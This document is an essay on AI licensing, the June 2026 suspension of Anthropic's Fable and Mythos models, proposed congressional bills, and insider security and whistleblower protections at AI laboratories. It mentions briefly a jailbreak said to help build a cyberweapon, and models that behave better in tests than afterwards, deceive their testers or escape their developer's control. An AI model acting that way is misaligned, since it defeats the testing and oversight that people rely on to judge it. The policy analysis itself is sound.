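A state can also restrain someone because officials think he is dangerous. Between 2005 and 2012, English courts gave thousands of offenders an indeterminate sentence called imprisonment for public protection. After his minimum term, a prisoner had to persuade the parole board that he was safe to release, which usually meant taking courses that his prison might not offer. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that detaining three of these prisoners without proper access to courses had been arbitrary.

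Licensing restricts an activity for everyone who wants to do it. The aviation authority checks a would-be airline pilot's eyesight and flying without suspecting her of anything. If she fails, she can practise and try again, or choose another career.

This largely explains why liberals usually accept licences for pilots and reactors but not the detention of people predicted to be dangerous. A pilot faces the same published conditions as everyone else and can meet them by her own efforts. If she never meets them, she loses only one occupation. A detainee loses nearly everything because of a prediction about what he will choose to do, and he can't prove it wrong while he is locked up. Flying planes and running reactors also put strangers at risk, so those strangers have some claim to a say in how people do these things.

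Requiring a licence to train a large AI model seems more like licensing a reactor than detaining a person considered dangerous. The applicant is normally a company, which can still make other software if refused a licence. But engineers know a great deal about what makes a reactor safe, whereas nobody yet knows what would show that an advanced AI model is safe. If a licence required proof of safety, the company would be like a prisoner who cannot be released without completing a course that no prison offers. The comparison with reactors would also weaken if better algorithms made dangerous training possible at home, because individuals would then need permission to use their own computers.

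### How a licence would work

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how a licensing scheme might work. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and the licence could require secure hardware and protection against theft. OpenAI would then apply for a licence to train a model there, and would have to test it regularly for dangerous abilities, such as giving out information about biological or nuclear weapons. To offer the finished model to customers, OpenAI would need another licence, which could require it to show that the model behaved safely and that it had fixed any problems found in testing. After release, it would have to monitor the model for new problems and report them. Congress could combine these licences into one, or require only a release licence that depended on how the company had trained the model.

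A licence to release a model resembles drug approval. Anderljung and colleagues think the government may need to license training too, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. They cite two precedents. Americans need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

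Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the most dangerous AI work, and only if other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing existing models might be excessive. A milder option was to set safety standards and let a regulator fine companies that broke them, without requiring anyone to get permission first.

A licence's conditions can affect people other than the company that holds it. Smith suggests that developers might have to monitor what users type and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company already keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. If a licence required this, customers would lose some privacy.

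### Who has to prove what

Critics often complain that licensing presumes guilt. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* makes a version of this argument in response to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told Congress that companies should need a licence for large-scale AI work. The essay objects that licensing shifts the burden of proof to the innovator even when the evidence of danger is speculative. It adds that nobody can show in advance that a new model is safe, because nobody can know what it will do before it is built.

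The usual reply is that a licence is not a punishment. A company that fails to get one has no criminal record, and nobody has accused it of anything. That seems right, and it matters because the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. Approving a dangerous model does harm H, and refusing a safe one does harm C. Refusal is the less harmful choice on average if

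pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (C + H).

The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting the innocent is ten times as bad as acquitting the guilty, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In licensing, wrongly approving a model may be worse than wrongly refusing one. If approving a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, officials should refuse a licence whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

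But the same formula gives absurd results when the possible harm is extinction. Suppose that refusing a safe model leads to 8,000 deaths by delaying medical research, while approving a dangerous one kills all 8 billion people. Under the formula, officials should refuse any model with more than about a one in a million chance of being dangerous. No company could show that its model met this standard, so the licence would in effect be a ban. Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" argument in the hydrogen bomb case had a similar fault.

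Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the most restrictive response. They mainly discuss approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. They doubt that it suits AI as well as it suits drugs. Doctors know that many drugs damage the liver and can measure the damage well, but nobody has a comparable understanding of the harms an AI model might cause. Testers can also only check for dangers they have thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tested banks against bad scenarios, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices.

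An AI model may also behave better in a test than it does afterwards. Customers can change it after approval, so a regulator would have to decide how large a change makes it a new product. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone if it is never sold, but someone could steal an unreleased model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing could overcome some of these problems. Their doubts are about whether the method works, but they also support the rights objection. If a test can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, an official who relies on it to refuse a licence is guessing, and the applicant has nothing to correct.

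A licence could avoid much of this by requiring things the company controls, such as guarding its weights, running specified tests, keeping agents isolated during testing and reporting accidents. The company wouldn't have to prove that its model will never cause harm, just as a pilot doesn't have to prove that she will never crash. To refuse a company that had met these requirements, officials would need evidence about its particular model. This would be fairer to applicants, but it would allow a dangerous model through if nobody had thought of the right test.

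### Why not wait and sue?

The Law & Liberty essay favors relying on existing law, including liability for certain harms, and postponing rules against extinction until regulators know more about how AI might cause it. It also questions whether the threat is real, arguing that an AI with no evolved will to dominate would have no motive for malice, and that one intelligent enough to destroy humanity by accident would surely understand what it was doing. The second argument is unconvincing, because an AI could understand what people want without acting on it.

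Liability works well for moderate harms. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to be careful, and nobody has to ask permission. But the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that a company has too little reason to be careful if the damage could exceed what it is able to pay. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone, its own expected loss is at most $100 million. The expected number of deaths is 800,000, which is a loss of $8 trillion at $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use. After an extinction, there would also be no court to make the company pay anything.

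This argument supports acting beforehand only against harms too large for anyone to pay for, so it doesn't justify licensing a chatbot that might give bad tax advice. Carpenter and Ezell also note that approval schemes often exist alongside liability, so a government could license the few most dangerous projects and let the courts deal with the rest.

### Officials, incumbents and large companies

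A licensing agency would also have power over who gets to build AI models. The Law & Liberty essay predicts that established companies would lobby the agency to keep out competitors. It expects officials to be too cautious, because they would be blamed for approving a model that caused trouble, while hardly anyone would find out if they refused one that would have cured a disease. The essay also argues that detailed rules would soon be out of date, while vague ones would let officials stop almost anything.

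These are largely practical objections, but on the republican view, depending on an official's goodwill is also a loss of freedom. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller companies, independent experts, and a waiting period before regulators can take jobs in the industry. These measures should help with favouritism, but an agency would also need enough competent staff to make reasoned decisions. Smith notes that most of the relevant expertise is in industry and universities. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

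*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes regulating large AI companies themselves instead of particular models or uses. Most proposals apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an increasingly poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller version of its o1 model, which was trained to reason before answering. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10²⁶ operations above which California's SB 1047 would have applied. Such models also improve when they are given more compute to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

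Even counting the operations is difficult. Lawmakers have to decide whether to include the work lost when a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, and whether to include the operations one model uses to produce text that another learns from. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these questions by covering any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. The regulator could then look at everything those companies do, including how they protect their research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage their safety systems.

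Regulating by company size would spare the professor and the start-up, and established companies could hardly use the rules to exclude small rivals, which would be exempt. However, a small company with an unusually efficient method might escape regulation until it grew or legislators amended the law. One could also object that this regulates a company for what it is, much like detaining a person for being dangerous, although a company chooses to spend a billion dollars a year on AI research and can stop. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, and their main aim for now is to help the public and the government learn how serious the risks are.

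### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

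The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. It said someone had asked Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and the model had found a few minor, already known ones that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein reports a much more alarming account from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

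If Sacks was right, there was a good case for acting quickly. But both accounts came from people with a stake in the dispute, and the public couldn't check either one. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered foreign nationals from everywhere and didn't say what military use the models had enabled.

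The legal basis was also doubtful. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to her country. Commerce would have to argue that a user who reads a model's answers has received the model's technology, although she never sees its weights or code. Its best argument is probably that rivals can train their own models on large numbers of answers. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a considerable stretch, because under Commerce's own guidance merely potential access to technology doesn't count. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies, so challengers have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

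The order was formally a licence requirement, but it had little in common with a pilot's licence, because it applied to one company and the government published no conditions that the company could meet. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic on a work visa lost access because of her nationality, though nobody suspected her of wrongdoing. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

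On 26 June, Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change. Anthropic therefore works under something like a licence, on terms that Congress never debated and that its competitors don't face.

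In June 2026 the United States had no licensing law for AI, yet an official took a model away from what Anthropic says were hundreds of millions of users within hours. This weakens the Law & Liberty essay's case for relying on existing law. Someone who fears official discretion has a reason to want a statute that sets out when the government may take a model away from users and how a company can challenge the decision. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

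### The bills in Congress

Two of the proposals that followed would let the government stop a dangerous model without making every developer ask permission first. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on 23 July. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill's definition of such a risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage (PolicyRisk, *FRONTIER Act*). The bill would license the outside organisations that check developers (*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*), but not the developers themselves.

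Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act became public in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft uses similar figures for deaths and damage, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The Sanders-Casar bill instead relies on a ban backed by prison terms of up to 20 years.

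| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Proof required | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 suspension | Any foreign national's use of two named models | Commerce Secretary | None set out in the letter | Talks with Commerce, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | Commerce Secretary | A written finding, or a preliminary one for a provisional order | Presumably a lawsuit once the order is in force |
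| Draft AEGIS Act | Foreseeable, imminent risk on a similar scale, from one of three listed causes | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Evidence that persuades the judge | Presumably a higher court |
| Sanders-Casar prison terms | Breaking the ban, which extends to systems with a "precursor" trait | Prosecutors, then a jury | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but no proof that the system would cause harm | Ordinary criminal appeal |

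The AEGIS draft would give developers the most protection. Commerce could not have met the draft's standard in June if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, though it might have if Sacks's is. Anthropic benefits from a rule that would have made the order against it harder to obtain, which is a reason to read the draft carefully but doesn't make the rule a bad one. Requiring a court order need not cause a dangerous delay, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. The evidence may be the draft's weaker point, because developers could pay the outside evaluators whose warnings would reach Commerce, although the payment couldn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

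Both triggers specify how large the harm must be, but "imminent risk" doesn't specify how likely it must be. A judge might have to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths next month is enough. Imminence also excludes the slower dangers that worry many supporters of AI regulation. A model that sped up research leading to an uncontrollable system three years later would probably not satisfy either trigger.

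Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the policy framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework therefore combines a test of the model with a test of the company, the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the draft as early and private. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a separate draft by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

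A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit them for government testing before release, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The Energy Department could propose a different threshold, but only Congress could approve it. That limits official discretion, but the rule could go out of date in the way Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

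The Sanders-Casar bill does address slower dangers, because it applies before a risk is imminent. Its prison terms resemble those for preparing a crime, such as making a bomb, but a bomb-maker intends to kill people, while an AI researcher may sincerely expect her system to help them. A defender could reply that the law also punishes people who run dangerous machinery without permission, whatever their intentions. Under federal law, someone who wilfully operates a nuclear reactor without a licence faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if he means to injure the United States. Twenty years for a well-meaning researcher would be twice the ordinary maximum for the reactor operator. The operator can also apply for a licence, and he knows whether he has a reactor. The researcher could not get permission for a banned system and might not know whether hers "could lead to" superintelligence.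 Prison would be easier to defend for someone who deliberately kept training a clearly defined kind of model after officials had ordered her to stop.

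## Privacy and speech of people who work at AI laboratories

An AI company that wants to keep its model weights secret has to worry about its own staff, whether or not a licence requires secrecy. An employee could copy the weights for a foreign government, reveal a secret training method in conversation, or tamper with a model so that it fails later. Companies usually guard against this by monitoring employees whom nobody suspects and making them promise to keep quiet, even though employees are often the first to find out that a model is dangerous.

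### What an employee could take

Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files were about Google's AI chips and data centres, and model weights would have been more valuable to steal. Prosecutors said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

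*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. At the third level, a company checks the background of every employee, screens anyone with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious colleagues. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking secrets, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The finding does not cover how many innocent employees also behave worryingly, so it is a weaker reason to report colleagues than it sounds.

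The fourth level borrows from the programme that vets people who handle American nuclear weapons. It includes some monitoring of employees with direct access to the weights, occasional integrity tests, and security systems that most staff can't see. RAND admits that nobody is sure how well integrity tests predict misconduct, though some tests seem to deter it. At the fifth level, nobody may approach the stored weights unsupervised. RAND offers these levels as a guide to what each degree of protection would require, and doesn't claim that every company needs the highest.

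*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. These techniques are harder to guard than model weights, because an employee can remember a valuable technique and disclose it in one conversation, while the weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte of storage. At the top two levels, protecting such techniques could therefore require government-standard vetting and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open whether any technique warrants these measures.

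Laboratories disclose little about how they monitor their own staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scanners and limited who could discuss certain projects in shared offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take the precautions at the two lowest levels and could probably begin on the third, which includes an insider threat programme. But practice seems uneven. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that laboratories sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops.

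### How an insider threat programme works

An insider threat programme combines vetting and monitoring to stop theft, leaks or sabotage by insiders. It usually starts before an employee's first day, with a check of her criminal record, qualifications and past jobs. After that, software on her laptop records which files she opens and copies, and may scan her messages for secrets. Need-to-know access limits her to the files her work requires.

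Some programmes also score employees' behaviour. The software learns each employee's normal habits, such as when she logs in and how much she downloads, and flags large departures from them. A company can add personnel records, on the theory that someone with a bad review or a missed promotion is more likely to steal. If an employee's score gets bad enough, the system can suspend her access or refer her to an investigator.

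As with surveillance of the public, most alarms from software that monitors employees for theft would be false. In a laboratory with two thieves among 5,000 employees, software with a 1% error rate would flag about 50 innocent people. It may also be especially likely to flag an employee who is preparing to report a danger, because she does things a thief might also do, such as opening test results from outside her team, saving copies, staying late, quarrelling with her manager and contacting a lawyer.

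The parts of a security programme differ greatly in how much they reveal about an employee. Need-to-know access reveals almost nothing, and a log of who opened the model weights reveals only what she did at work. Reading her messages to friends, or giving her a risk score based on her health or debts, reveals much more.

RAND also describes controls that limit how much data anyone can take. For example, researchers could run any code they like on a machine holding the weights, but each could get only one gigabyte of output from it per month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to copy a terabyte, or about eight years if she could compress a useful version to a tenth of that size. The cap would stop her without anyone having to read her messages. But 50 researchers working together could take the compressed version in two months, so the company would still have to trust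 some of them not to conspire, and the cap would not protect ideas.

### What a government clearance adds

If AI work became a national security matter, some staff might need a government security clearance. The standard American questionnaire asks about relatives, foreign friends, debts, drug use and some mental health conditions, and investigators may interview neighbours and former spouses. Some agencies also require a lie detector test. Employees who get a clearance have to report things like foreign travel. With few exceptions, only US citizens can get one, so a clearance requirement would exclude many of the people who now do AI research in America.

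Background-check records also put the people in them at risk if they are stolen. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen its records of background investigations on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had not applied for an investigation themselves, and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. A clearance system for AI laboratories would create similar records, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find researchers with debts or secrets.

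In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court made it very hard to challenge the denial of a security clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. It said that such decisions should err, if they must, "on the side of denials". A researcher denied a clearance because of her family abroad could probably still bring a constitutional claim, but that board could not decide whether she was really a risk.

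In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract workers without security clearances at a NASA laboratory objected to background checks that asked them about drug treatment and asked their references for any adverse information. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some interest in keeping personal information private, but held that the questions were reasonable, partly because a statute limited what the government could do with the answers. The government could probably ask similar questions of AI researchers who worked for it under contract.

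A clearance can also restrict what people write for the rest of their lives. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency, as he had agreed to do when he joined. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still made him hand over everything he earned from it. Five former officials later challenged the wider system of prepublication review, complaining of long delays and vague standards, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2021.

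For an AI researcher, such review would cover much more than trade secrets. If she left her laboratory because she thought it reckless, she might have to send an article about it to the government before publishing. Officials could legitimately remove a method for stealing model weights, but they might also be tempted to remove an account of their own failure to act.

### The law for private employees

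The First Amendment limits what the government may do to speakers. It does not bind private companies, which employ most AI researchers, so a company can generally fire an employee for criticising it unless another law forbids that. If the government ordered laboratories to silence their staff, or made silence a condition of a licence, employees could challenge the order or condition. They would have a much weaker claim if companies imposed the same silence on their own initiative.

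The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require or even suggest a lie detector test. It makes an exception for investigating a specific theft when the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect the employee. The Act does not stop the government from testing contractors' staff in some defence and intelligence work, so an engineer could lose this protection when her employer signs a classified contract. It also probably doesn't cover software that scores her behaviour from her emails and login times, although she might find that more intrusive than a polygraph test.

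Federal labour law lets most private-sector employees discuss pay and working conditions with each other, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors, which could rule out many senior researchers. It also protects only some safety warnings. Engineers who complain together that long hours are making them careless in tests are probably discussing working conditions, but an engineer who warns that a model could help a terrorist probably isn't, because the danger is to people outside the workplace.

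California, where several leading laboratories are headquartered, goes further by protecting privacy in its constitution against private companies as well as the state, although courts expect less privacy on an employer's computers. State law also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. That should help the OpenAI researcher who publicly supported the Sanders-Casar bill, if he works in California. Cappelletti names both him and the Google DeepMind engineer who joined him, so at least some employees feel free to disagree with their industry in public, though the number who decided not to is unknown.

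### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, he risked losing nearly $2 million of equity in the company that he had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that the promise would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts, which can't have been necessary to protect a secret.

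After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. But Bullock and Arnold point out that the law hadn't changed, so another company could propose similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep her quiet.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop making staff promise not to criticise them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked for a culture that tolerated open criticism, and for protection for anyone who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets. Their main complaint was that ordinary whistleblower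 laws mostly cover illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved conduct that was legal.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 complaint in which OpenAI employees told financial regulators that the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting securities fraud. Such complaints rest on the theory that a company misleads investors if it breaks its public safety promises. Wilson and colleagues note that a company could avoid such complaints by making no safety promises.

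Wilson and colleagues quote one anonymous AI employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, and another who thought that contacting the government would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Supporters of a new law chose these few remarks, so they don't show how common such fear still is. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His case shows that people can leave and speak, but an employee who has to resign before warning anyone loses access to the evidence.

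Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it had dismissed her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either.

### Who may report what

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who reasonably feared that a model would kill 20 people would have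 to rely on another law.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The final law, SB 53, covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computers and sees an alarming test result may not qualify. But "illusion" seems too strong, because an older California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. SB 53 also expanded what the engineer can safely report by making more conduct illegal, including some false statements about catastrophic risk.

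U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 and sent it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Federal employees already have a similar protection, as do contractors' staff if the danger relates to their federal contract. The bill would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal model weights, and no contract could waive its protections.

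Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government beforehand. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have fired her for this under existing law. The bill would probably have protected her if she had evidence about that particular test. Bullock and Arnold expect it would not protect reports of highly speculative dangers, or any disclosure to the media. It might therefore not protect a researcher who simply believed that superintelligence would kill everyone.

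The bill has wide support but has not passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups urging the responsible committee to act. In late September 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by early December. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley, a Republican, would have to reintroduce the bill as a member of the minority.

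Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to one sponsor's office, a draft federal package would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models, including California's. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, so employees in California would be worse off only if Congress replaced their current protections with weaker ones.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. It has the widest reach of the three, covering contractors, former staff and job applicants, and it makes the employer prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. It protects reports of lawbreaking, not of danger as such. This limit matters less than it would in America, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company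 that ignored such a risk would probably be breaking the law. However, the directive does little for researchers in San Francisco.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | In force since January 2026 |
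| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses, breaches of federal law | Government officials or people in the company | Not passed |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |

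### When secrecy silences a warning

Limiting access to secrets reduces the number of possible whistleblowers as well as possible thieves. Suppose 1,000 employees can see both a model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a thief and a 1 in 100 chance of being willing to report a serious danger. The chance that at least one is a thief is about 10%, and at least one would almost certainly report a serious danger. If the company limits access to 20 people, the chance of a thief falls to 0.2%, but the chance that anyone would report the danger falls to 18%.

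Limited access may also keep people from understanding what they see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that fewer people know the whole of an important technique. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar division of knowledge at the aircraft maker Boeing, where ten more employees came forward with safety concerns after two whistleblowers had died. Each had seen some hazards, but they hadn't known about each other, so none could give a full account of the problems. At an AI laboratory, one team might know that a model had deceived its testers, while another knew that the company was about to give the model access to customers' computers.

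An AI company can restrict access to its model weights more tightly than access to its test results. It could limit the weights to 20 people and still let 1,000 read most of the safety results, because those results would help a thief very little. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret, even if the method of testing is. A report that explains exactly how a model helped design a germ would be dangerous to circulate, but the company could still tell its staff that the model had failed the test without telling them how.

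### Did they agree to it?

A defender of strict monitoring can argue that employees of AI laboratories accept the rules by contract, are paid very well, and can work elsewhere if they dislike the rules. This argument has some force, because a researcher who asks for access to the weights has little reason to complain that the company records when she opens them, and many of these employees have far better alternatives than most workers do.

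Consent to a job isn't consent to everything an employer might later demand. OpenAI gave Kokotajlo its terms when he was leaving, after he had earned the equity he stood to lose. A company gives employees little choice when it makes them promise silence to keep equity they already own. It would be different if the company had explained the terms before they joined and offered extra pay for accepting them.

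Changing employers may not help either. If the few American companies at the frontier of AI all adopt the same rules, or the government imposes them, a specialist can escape them only by changing her field. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, has even less choice. If she loses her job, she normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. She may consider that risk before complaining, even if her manager never mentions it.

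An employee of an AI laboratory can't sign away other people's rights. Her friends haven't agreed to let her employer read what they write to her, and her husband hasn't agreed to appear in a clearance file. If she promises never to mention a danger, she gives up her own freedom to speak, and the people in danger lose the chance to hear her. Her consent is therefore a much stronger justification for logging her access to the model weights than for a promise not to warn anyone.

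### Someone cleared to listen

A protected channel to a government office could let employees report dangers while keeping most secrets. The office would need staff with clearances and enough technical knowledge to judge a complaint. Wilson and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers share trade secrets with such an office but not with the public. A federal law already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't clearly cover dangers that are legal.

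American intelligence agencies already have inspectors general, who can receive secret complaints and pass urgent ones to Congress. In 2019 one of them judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting head of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Because a cleared channel can fail if one official can block it, an AI whistleblower would need a second place to go, such as a congressional committee. She might also need to keep her security clearance. Congress has forbidden agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation for whistleblowing, but after the Supreme Court's decision in *Egan* she would have to rely mostly on officials to enforce that ban.

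According to Wilson and colleagues, the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by one of the Boeing whistleblowers. They propose letting an AI employee go to federal court if the department has not decided her complaint within 180 days. That would help her recover her job or her pay, but a dangerous model could be on sale long before then, so the office that receives her safety warning would need a deadline of days or weeks.

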